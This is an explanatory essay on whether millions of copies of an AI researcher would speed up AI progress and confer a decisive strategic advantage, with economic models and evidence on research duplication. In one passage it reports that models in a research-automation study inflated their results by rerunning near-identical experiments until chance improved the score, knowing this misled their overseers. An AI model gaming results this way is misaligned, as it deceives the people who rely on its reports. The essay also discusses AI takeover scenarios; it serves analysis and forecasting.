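# Would millions of copies of a top AI researcher bring a proportional strategic advantage?

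## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Training an advanced AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same machines to run many copies at once, each working on a separate task. If the system can do the work of a leading AI researcher, the developer in effect gains a research staff whose size depends on how many chips it has. Many arguments about the future of AI start from this point. Some proponents expect AI progress to speed up dramatically soon afterwards, and some expect the first developer with such a system, or the state behind it, to gain a lead that no rival can close.

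These arguments often rest on the assumption that research output, and later economic and military power, would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies. A copy is one running instance of an AI system that can do a top AI researcher's work. Economists have long studied how adding researchers to a field affects its progress, and much of their evidence is relevant to this assumption. Some of it may not apply, because no field has ever suddenly multiplied its number of researchers by thousands.

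AI systems cannot yet do all of a top researcher's work, but they do a growing share of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which the share of its research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. They take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

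### How the claim developed

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the implied repetition, in which a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Good's argument depends on how clever the machine is, so it needs only one machine at a time and the number of copies plays no part.

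Copying is more prominent in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a review of the book, Miles Brundage notes that Bostrom counted the ability to copy an AI among its "enormous" advantages over biological minds, along with the ease of editing it and of expanding its memory and processing power. Bostrom also asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future, which is the strategic half of the claim.

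In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of an AI could run at once. Adapting estimates from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed a system that needs 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power used to train it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky argued that this many AIs, with merely human abilities, could overpower humanity if they acted together. Because his argument concerns AIs united against people, it lends little support to the idea that one developer would get ahead of another. He answered the objection about a balance of power between developers by supposing that their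 AIs might coordinate with each other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the same kind of count to AI research in *Situational Awareness* (2024), in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He estimated that by about 2027 a leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. When he wrote, a leading lab had a few hundred researchers and engineers. His estimate rests on the rough assumption that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step. Aschenbrenner added that the developer could instead run fewer copies faster, such as a million at about 100 times human speed.

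The best-known image is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It consists of millions of instances of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagined 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world and asked what a national security adviser should worry about. One worry was that whoever controlled them could gain "decisive or dominant power".

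### Five premises

Laid out as an argument, the claim has five premises:

1. A developer with one such system can run millions of copies of it.
2. Millions of copies add up to proportionally more research effort, meaning the total useful research work done at a given time, after duplication and other losses.
3. More research effort brings proportionally faster progress in AI.
4. Faster progress feeds on itself, because better AI means more copies or better ones.
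5. A lead in AI research becomes a strategic advantage, economic and military.

There is fairly wide agreement that a developer could run millions of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's current computing power could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. They argue that so many extra researchers could speed up progress substantially, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This is a fair reason to expect some gain from a larger workforce, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the gain, since losing researchers can hurt far more than adding the same number helps. For example, a lab with too few chips for its current staff would suffer if most of those staff left, but might gain little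 by hiring ten times as many.

Chan and colleagues do not assume proportional returns. They list four frictions: diminishing returns, including from duplicated work; limited computing power and data; tasks that are hard to automate; and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether a research lead would bring power, in a dissent included in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technological edge will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its edge outweighs its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Leading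 AI developers now spend many times that budget, so they would need a smaller multiple, but the same reasoning applies.

One way AI research could lead to power more generally is by speeding up research in every other field. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) notes that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Total research effort must therefore grow much faster once AI labour becomes comparable in size to human labour. MacAskill concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade, with smaller gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

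### A strong version and a weak one

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. "Proportional" means an elasticity of one, so a hundred times the input gives a hundred times the output. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times the input gives only ten times the output, because the output's multiple is the input's multiple raised to the power of the elasticity, and 100^0.5 is 10.

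Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects. If research effort responds to the number of copies with an elasticity of 0.5, and the pace of progress responds to effort with an elasticity of 0.5, then the pace responds to the number of copies with an elasticity of 0.25. In that case, 10,000 times as many copies would make progress only ten times as fast, far short of a proportional increase.

The strong version of the claim is that strategic power grows in proportion to the number of copies. The weak version requires only that the gain be large enough to be decisive, which can be true even when returns fall far short of proportional.

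Aschenbrenner, for example, holds the weak version and rejects the strong one. He concedes that a million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster, because the computing power for experiments would stay limited. He expects progress to become about ten times as fast, which he calls conservative. Ten times the pace from a million times the effort is an elasticity of about one sixth. By his estimate, better algorithms had been raising the efficiency of AI about tenfold every two years. At ten times that pace, a decade of progress would fit into one year and raise efficiency 100,000-fold. He expects this to lead to vastly superhuman AI and a decisive military advantage.

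Aschenbrenner also thinks the conclusion could hold even if progress were not self-sustaining. He borrows a distinction from growth economics between permanent and temporary increases in the growth rate. Raising a country's spending on science from 1% to 20% of its output could speed up growth for decades, even though a one-time boost would not raise the growth rate permanently. A sudden rise in the number of AI researchers could speed up progress in the same way, even if the acceleration later faded.

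Amodei doesn't expect proportional returns either. He proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. The limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He still thinks that having many more talented researchers could speed up the discovery of major new tools in biology by ten times or more.

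The strong version therefore has few defenders among the writers who made the argument famous. It persists mostly in how people use the headcount, as if 100 million researchers would make 100 million researchers' worth of progress. Evidence of duplicated work or scarce computing power counts directly against the strong version, but it counts against the weak version only if the losses would cancel most of a very large increase.

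Proportional returns would not guarantee an advantage either. If two rivals each multiply their research by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. Grace similarly argues that all the instances of an AI system could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive lead, because different parties may control different instances.

### The basic equation

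Several recent models of AI-driven research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Ord writes it as:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In AI, it can stand for software quality, such as how much work a system gets out of a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. L is the number of researchers working at the same time, whether people or copies, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is.

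The duplication exponent, λ, accounts for what economists call the stepping-on-toes effect, in which researchers who work at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. Doubling the pace of research takes twice as many researchers at λ = 1 and four times as many at λ = 0.5.

β is the difficulty exponent, which reflects how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A. The left-hand side then becomes the percentage growth rate of technology, and the right-hand side becomes δ · L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. At β = 1 the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles, so a developer that wants steady growth has to keep adding researchers.

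If duplication and coordination are the only losses, research effort is L^λ. The equation assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to that effort at any given level of technology, and this assumption needs testing. The equation has no term for the computing power that experiments use, or for steps that must be done in sequence. Chan and colleagues, who use the same equation, leave out computing power and data for simplicity. They also warn that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

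When copies do all the research, L equals the computing power available to run them multiplied by A, the efficiency of the software. Each improvement in A therefore enlarges the workforce looking for the next improvement, which creates a feedback loop. With the hardware fixed, the loop speeds up if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above one and slows down if they are below one. Rapid, self-reinforcing progress from better software alone is called a software intelligence explosion. Ord points out that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a labour explosion, in which copies become more numerous but not smarter. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent.

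### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The word also refers to how fast that happens. In a faster takeoff, the same lead in months gives a project a larger lead in capability. Bostrom argued on these grounds that the leading project could win even if a competitor began its own takeoff before the leader's had finished.

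Grace gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". This is a high standard, and the advantage needed to meet it depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A developer could earn enormous profits from its copies, or a state could gain a real edge in cyber operations, without coming near this standard.

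### The running example

If a developer with 4,000 human researchers trained a system that could do a top AI researcher's work and ran 20 million copies of it, its number of researchers would rise 5,000-fold. If the pace of progress rose in proportion, progress that used to take a year would take an hour and 45 minutes, even before any feedback from better software.

Chan and colleagues derive their central estimate of 20 million copies from the text-generating capacity of OpenAI's computers, assuming that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. They allow for a factor of ten either way, from 2 million to 200 million copies, so the rise would be between 500-fold and 50,000-fold.

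The starting figure is also a matter of judgement. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be behind the biggest innovations. If there are 50 such people, 20 million copies would be a 400,000-fold increase. The example treats all 4,000 employees as equal to a copy, so it gives a smaller increase than if it counted only the best of them.

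## How many copies could run, and what one copy is worth

The figure of 20 million copies comes from a calculation in the supplement to the paper by Chan and colleagues. They estimate that OpenAI's computers produce about ten trillion tokens a day. To convert a researcher's working day into tokens, they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing ten trillion by half a million gives 20 million.

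Their range of 2 million to 200 million comes from varying the tokens per working day tenfold either way, from 50,000 to 5 million. They hold the computers' daily output fixed, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The calculation counts eight-hour working days. An instance that ran around the clock could complete three of these every 24 hours, so about 7 million instances could do the work of 20 million researchers. The running example ignores this and counts one copy per researcher.

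### Why the estimates differ

The method comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) gives a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI seemed to be running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion computing operations per token, which implies between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second, based on usage, added about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at roughly 4,000 tokens each, to the traffic from other companies' software, for a total of about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

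The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI could deploy 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which were collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could deploy only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

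Some earlier writers divided a developer's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. Using a common guess of 10^15 operations a second for the brain, Epoch AI gets only about 100,000 workers.

| Basis for one worker | Tokens per working day | Workers | Rise over 4,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output on RE-Bench | 0.5 million | 20 million | 5,000-fold |
| Human thinking speed | 0.24 million | 80 million | 20,000-fold |
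| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million | 600-fold to 6,000-fold |
| Computing power of a brain | none used | 100,000 | 25-fold |

Aschenbrenner assumes 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in eight hours, which is near the bottom of the range that Chan and colleagues allow. This low rate helps explain why his headcount is as high as 100 million.

The figures based on what models actually use seem more relevant than those based on human thought, since a developer pays for the tokens its own system needs. They are still uncertain. The RE-Bench average shows how much models write when given a working day, but it doesn't show that they do a top researcher's day of work. The number of tokens also depends on how engineers set the system up. Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a case from the reasoning test ARC, where the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6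 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Keeping that reasoning, and condensing old material when space ran short, nearly tripled the model's score and cut its output to a sixth of what it had been.

### Running costs and paying customers

The estimate is based on today's running costs. An expert-level system could easily cost more to run at first, because developers often get their best results from models that are larger or think for longer. If each working day took ten times as much computing power, the developer would start with 2 million copies.

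That handicap might not last. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a tenfold handicap would disappear within a year. But part of the fall probably comes from better chips, and that part would not help a developer whose hardware stayed the same.

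The supply of tokens may be higher than Chan and colleagues assume. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate, its 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025 would now be nearly 90 trillion, compared with the 10 trillion in the supplement. Larger models would reduce the difference because they need more computing power per token.

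More importantly, the calculation assigns all of OpenAI's inference compute, the computing power that runs trained systems, to research. Customers now use much of it, and half of Epoch AI's token estimate is a count of their messages. To run all 20 million copies, a developer would have to switch off the products that bring in its revenue while computing power is very expensive. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A state might pay for such a project, and a company might do it for a few months if it expected to gain a great deal. Otherwise, a developer would more likely move only part of its inference compute to research. With a tenth of it, the developer could run 2 million copies.

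It could also run copies on computing power now used for other work. Epoch AI estimated that inference took about 44% of OpenAI's total computing power, so running copies on the rest as well would multiply their number by about 2.3. But the copies would then have no computing power left to train models or test their ideas.

If an expert-level system cost ten times as much to run and only a tenth of inference compute went to research, the developer would have 200,000 copies, 50 times its 4,000 researchers. Neither assumption is extreme, so premise 1, that a developer could run millions of copies, is plausible but less certain than the agreement on it suggests, at least for the first months after such a system appears. Still, no company could come close to a 50-fold increase by hiring.

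### More copies, faster copies or more thinking

A developer does not have to spend its tokens on numbers. It can also run each copy faster or let each copy think for longer before it acts. If N is the number of copies, s their speed compared with a human researcher, and d the number of tokens that they spend on each piece of work compared with the RE-Bench average, then in the running example

N × s × d = 20 million.

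The developer could run 20 million copies at human speed, or 200,000 at 100 times human speed. It could also run 2 million copies at human speed that each think ten times as much about every step, or 20,000 that think ten times as much and run at 100 times human speed.

The formula understates how much computing capacity it takes to run copies faster. A copy working at human speed produces half a million tokens in eight hours, or about 17 a second, so a copy at 100 times that speed would have to produce about 1,700 a second. Chips generate text most efficiently when they handle many requests together. To speed up any one request, an operator usually has to put fewer of them on each chip, which lowers total output. The developer therefore loses more than 99 copies for each one that it speeds up 100-fold. Epoch AI left speed out of its estimate.

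Making copies faster may still be more useful than running more of them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns against equating one researcher who works ten times as fast with a team of ten. The faster researcher is more like someone who has ten days to work for each day that passes outside, whereas ten colleagues rarely get ten times as much done as one person. How much this matters depends on how many research steps have to wait for earlier ones.

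Extra thinking can make a system more reliable at work roughly within its abilities, but Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that current systems cannot do with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, it doesn't matter how a developer divides its tokens among running more copies, running them faster and having each one think longer.

### Whether numbers can replace talent

In the basic equation, L is a headcount. A researcher who is half as productive counts as half a researcher, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the headcount with a model that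 separates the share of research tasks an AI can do at all from how efficiently it does them.

Millions of copies of a mediocre system might find an important idea simply because there are so many of them. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding it, the chance that 20 million copies all miss it is about two in a billion. But each copy's chance may be zero if the idea requires an understanding that the system lacks, and copies of one system are unlikely to be independent. Something also has to pick the good idea out of 20 million proposals, which is easy when a quick test gives a clear score and very hard when only an experienced researcher would see the point of the idea.

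More researchers can therefore make up for less talent in some kinds of research but not in others, and the value of extra copies depends heavily on which kind drives AI progress. Tom Davidson has said that only "double digits" of people may be behind the biggest innovations, which suggests that rare talent matters a great deal. If so, a system as good as the developer's average employee would multiply routine work 5,000-fold but might add almost nothing to the work that only a few dozen people can do.

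Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, takes nearly the opposite view. Favaro and Clark argue that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. AI systems are already good at this kind of work. Favaro and Clark add that research taste, the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust, may be another skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire.

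The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, offers some evidence for both sides. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes how one deep human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. AI systems have helped with four recent entries on the contest's public record of improvements. Separately, an AI method sped up a piece of chip code used in protein prediction by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task thought the method's strategy was like that of the best people but better executed.

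If numbers are a poor substitute for talent, the number of copies could overstate or understate their value. A million mediocre copies may be worth less than one excellent researcher. But Chan and colleagues point out that improving each copy's ability would then be worth more than their model allows, because they assume that research labour rises only in proportion to capability. A system slightly better than any living researcher might find things that no number of today's researchers would find. The comparison with first-year students applies to any system that a developer runs in millions before it can do a top researcher's work. It does not apply directly to the copies in the running example, which can do that work by definition.

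### How near current systems are

AI systems perform best when someone else has set the goal and progress is easy to measure. In an April 2026 project at Anthropic, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their work was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. They also had unusually quick feedback, because Anthropic chose small models for which each training run took less than two hours. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

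Anthropic also gives each new model the narrower task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the model doesn't have to choose what to work on. Build Fast with AI's *AI news today August 24 2026* (2026) reports that on the speedrun, where the task is to improve the training method, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and a record that dozens of people had built up over months.

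AI systems have done much worse at inventing something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a technique for improving a trained model. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

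Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. That would be a serious problem with 20 million copies, since someone would have to check what each one reported. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique during training did better but still failed to match it, which suggests that coming up with ideas and carrying them out both remain difficult.

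In a July 2026 study for the Princeton evaluation project CRUX, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of research papers that were not yet public. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected them. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' weakness to a lack of creativity and judgement. The test is demanding because the original authors may prefer work that resembles their own, but few people are better placed to judge answers to their questions.

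Anthropic has tried to measure judgement in single research decisions. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when the human researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

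The 64% figure shows rapid improvement, but the comparison is lenient because the human choice in each case was a known mistake. The 20% figure is more relevant to the premise, because top researchers presumably stand out by making more of the strong choices, and the models usually did worse on those.

METR's latest results fit this pattern. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers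 a computer can check, but this is much harder for choices of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. The weakness extends beyond research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Even so, systems with these weaknesses already seem to speed up AI research considerably. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration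 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If METR is right, a developer is unlikely to go from 4,000 researchers to 20 million overnight. The developer's systems would take over one kind of work after another while people kept choosing the research directions. By the time a system could match the best of those people, the easier discoveries left for the copies in the example might already have been made.

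## Duplicated work in growing research fields

Premise 2 is that millions of copies add up to proportionally more research effort. The most direct reason to doubt it is that people who work on the same subject at the same time often find the same things. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had discovered that belt in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961. Borjas and Doran cite the case in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) as an example of how easily scientists miss work they could have read.

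When a second team discovers the same algorithm as the first, its work is worth almost nothing, because everyone could already use the first team's version. Repetition does have some value as a check. A developer would want an important result confirmed once or twice, but thousands more confirmations would add little.

Duplication gets worse as a field gets more crowded. Suppose that 10,000 discoveries are within reach of current knowledge, and that each researcher finds one of them at random in a year. Then 4,000 researchers would make about 3,300 different discoveries, since some would find the same one. Twenty million researchers would make all 10,000, only about three times as many, and an average of 2,000 researchers would find each one.

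In real fields, though, researchers try to avoid problems that someone else has taken, and some ideas are much harder to find than others, so a larger workforce can move on to the harder ones. If difficulty varies enough, the number of different discoveries keeps growing as a power of the number of researchers, with no ceiling. The basic equation assumes this kind of growth, and the duplication exponent, λ, is the power.

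### What λ measures

More exactly, λ is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to the number of researchers, holding everything else fixed, including the level of technology and the quality of the researchers. It measures only the immediate effect of adding researchers. At λ = 0.7, a developer that doubled its researchers overnight would make progress about 1.6 times as fast the next day. The difficulty exponent, β, captures any slowdown over the following years that happens because the best ideas have already been found.

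Historical data rarely separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find. If a field's workforce grows at a steady n percent a year and its technology at a steady g percent, the basic equation requires that λn = βg. An economist who knows both growth rates can work out the ratio λ/β, which equals g/n, but not either exponent alone. When a field's workforce grows quickly but its technology improves slowly, the cause might be heavy duplication or a dwindling supply of easy ideas. To isolate λ, the economist needs a case in which the number of researchers changes quickly for reasons unrelated to the state of the field.

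### Published estimates

Economists have nevertheless estimated the exponent many times, usually by relating some measure of new knowledge to research spending and existing knowledge. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled these estimates in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of why studies' results differ. The average estimate was around 0.2. At that value, doubling research resources would speed up research by only 15%.

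This estimate implies a much harsher penalty for adding researchers than AI forecasters usually assume, and it probably exaggerates that penalty. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured resources by labour, which is the input that copies would increase. They also found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique meant to isolate changes in research that had an outside cause. Errors in measuring research inputs tend to push ordinary estimates towards zero, so the higher figures may well be nearer the truth. But their meta-regression also showed some evidence of publication bias, and if journals favour large positive effects, the true average could be even lower than this estimate.

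Figures for single laboratories are similar. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* finds that among highly successful researchers at one leading American institution, the output of papers rises with funding at an elasticity of 0.33, while the quality of the papers falls slightly, at an elasticity of −0.11. But funding for one scientist is subject to limits, such as the scientist's own time, that need not apply to a whole field.

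### Mathematicians from the Soviet Union

One of the best natural experiments comes from mathematics. For decades the Soviet state restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and the two communities specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet authors published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 to the United States. Hardly anyone had expected this, so the Americans had not chosen their subjects with it in mind. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare American mathematicians in subjects that many of the newcomers worked on with those in subjects that few did.

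They used each American mathematician's publication record up to 1991 to predict their output for 1992 to 1999. The quarter whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics published 4,015 papers a year, compared with a predicted 5,062. The quarter with the least overlap published more than predicted. American mathematicians as a whole published about 607 fewer papers a year than the predicted 9,482, while the émigrés published 371. The combined total was no higher than the prediction for the Americans alone.

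A second calculation, which runs to 2008, is more favorable to the émigrés. The combined total exceeded the prediction by 284 papers a year, and the émigrés wrote 433. The margin of error is so wide that the true gain could be zero or equal to the émigrés' entire output. The gain in citations, a rough measure of quality, was small and could also be due to chance.

Most of the crowding-out probably had little to do with duplicated ideas, so it is weak evidence for a λ near zero. The number of research posts barely changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in the mathematics departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the strongest of these departments. When a Soviet mathematician took a post, an American often went without one. Some of the Americans moved to weaker institutions or left research, so the number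 of people doing mathematics may hardly have grown. Borjas and Doran compare countries and conclude that competition for journal space mattered as well as competition for jobs.

The newcomers were more useful than copies would be in one respect, because they knew different things from the people they joined. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. From 1992 to 2008, the average émigré in the United States also published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician. Even so, the short-run calculation showed no increase in total output.

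### The doubling of a research budget

Sudden increases in funding are another test. Between 1998 and 2003, the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen find no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research as a result. They also note that the budget grew by only 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. *Doubling Down* puts the rise at 73%, from $22 billion to $38 billion in 2020 dollars.

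The evidence on output is crude. Sachs, in *Is the NIH budget saturated?* (2007), counted papers that matched keywords such as "biology" and "neuron", and compared American laboratories with those elsewhere, whose budgets had not doubled. The American count showed no jump. For "neuron", it grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. If the extra money caused all of that difference, it added about 4% to the number of papers by the end of the period. Real spending rose by 66%, which would make the elasticity less than 0.1. The elasticity for American biomedical research as a whole would be somewhat higher, because its other funders' budgets did not rise in the same way.

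McNally (2012), in *2012 American Society for Clinical Investigation Presidential Address*, draws the opposite conclusion, crediting the larger budget with effectively doubling scientific output. She cites the number of PubMed papers on cancer and cardiovascular disease. But that count has no comparison group, and the number of papers was growing worldwide at the time. Sachs's comparison is better for this reason, though neither measures the quality of the papers.

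In *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) matched winners of a first major NIH grant with similar scientists who had not yet won one, 14,547 people in all. He did this for grants awarded before the expansion and again for grants awarded towards its end. In the richer period, winners published 14% fewer papers over the next five years, relative to their matches, and those papers drew 16% fewer citations. The decline was largest among the most able scientists, who seem to have chosen safer projects when money was easier to get.

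These results are per scientist, so total output could still have risen if the NIH funded enough additional people. They also point to a cause other than duplication. Scientists changed what they worked on because their incentives had changed, and it isn't obvious that copies would respond to a larger budget in the same way.

### Very large fields

A field can also grow so large that much of its work goes unnoticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that in fields with many papers a year, citations concentrate on already famous works, which new papers rarely displace. If readers cannot keep up, a good idea may have little effect on later research, and a later team may rediscover it, as NASA did with the radiation belt.

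However, size may not be the cause. Fields usually grow as they age, and researchers in a young field might try many approaches before settling on a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more people. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their paper's supplement that they cannot rule this out. Citations are also an indirect measure of progress, since a stable list of famous papers might just mean that a field's foundations are sound.

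Copies could read much faster than people, but they would have far more to read. If each of 20 million copies wrote a 1,000-token summary every day, each day's summaries would total 20 billion tokens, or 40,000 times what one copy writes in a working day. Each copy would have to ignore nearly all the summaries or rely on a system to pick out the few that mattered.

### What forecasters assume

AI forecasts commonly set λ at about 0.7 or 0.75, and some use 0.4 as a harsh case. These values have little evidence behind them. The higher two are largely judgement calls, informed by a loose reading of the economics. The 0.4 probably comes from studies of software engineering, where programmers have to fit their work into one shared product. None of these values was measured in AI research, and the average in the meta-regression is lower than all of them.

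The choice matters a great deal in the running example, where the workforce grows 5,000-fold. The pace of progress rises by a factor of 5,000^λ. This assumes that the copies have everything else they need, and it excludes any feedback from better software. The last column of the table uses the more cautious figure of 200,000 copies, 50 times the original workforce.

| λ | Speed-up with 20 million copies | Time to make a year's progress | Speed-up with 200,000 copies |
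|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000-fold | 1 hour 45 minutes | 50-fold |
| 0.75 | 590-fold | 15 hours | 19-fold |
| 0.7 | 390-fold | 23 hours | 15-fold |
| 0.4 | 30-fold | 12 days | 5-fold |
| 0.2 | 5.5-fold | 2 months | 2-fold |

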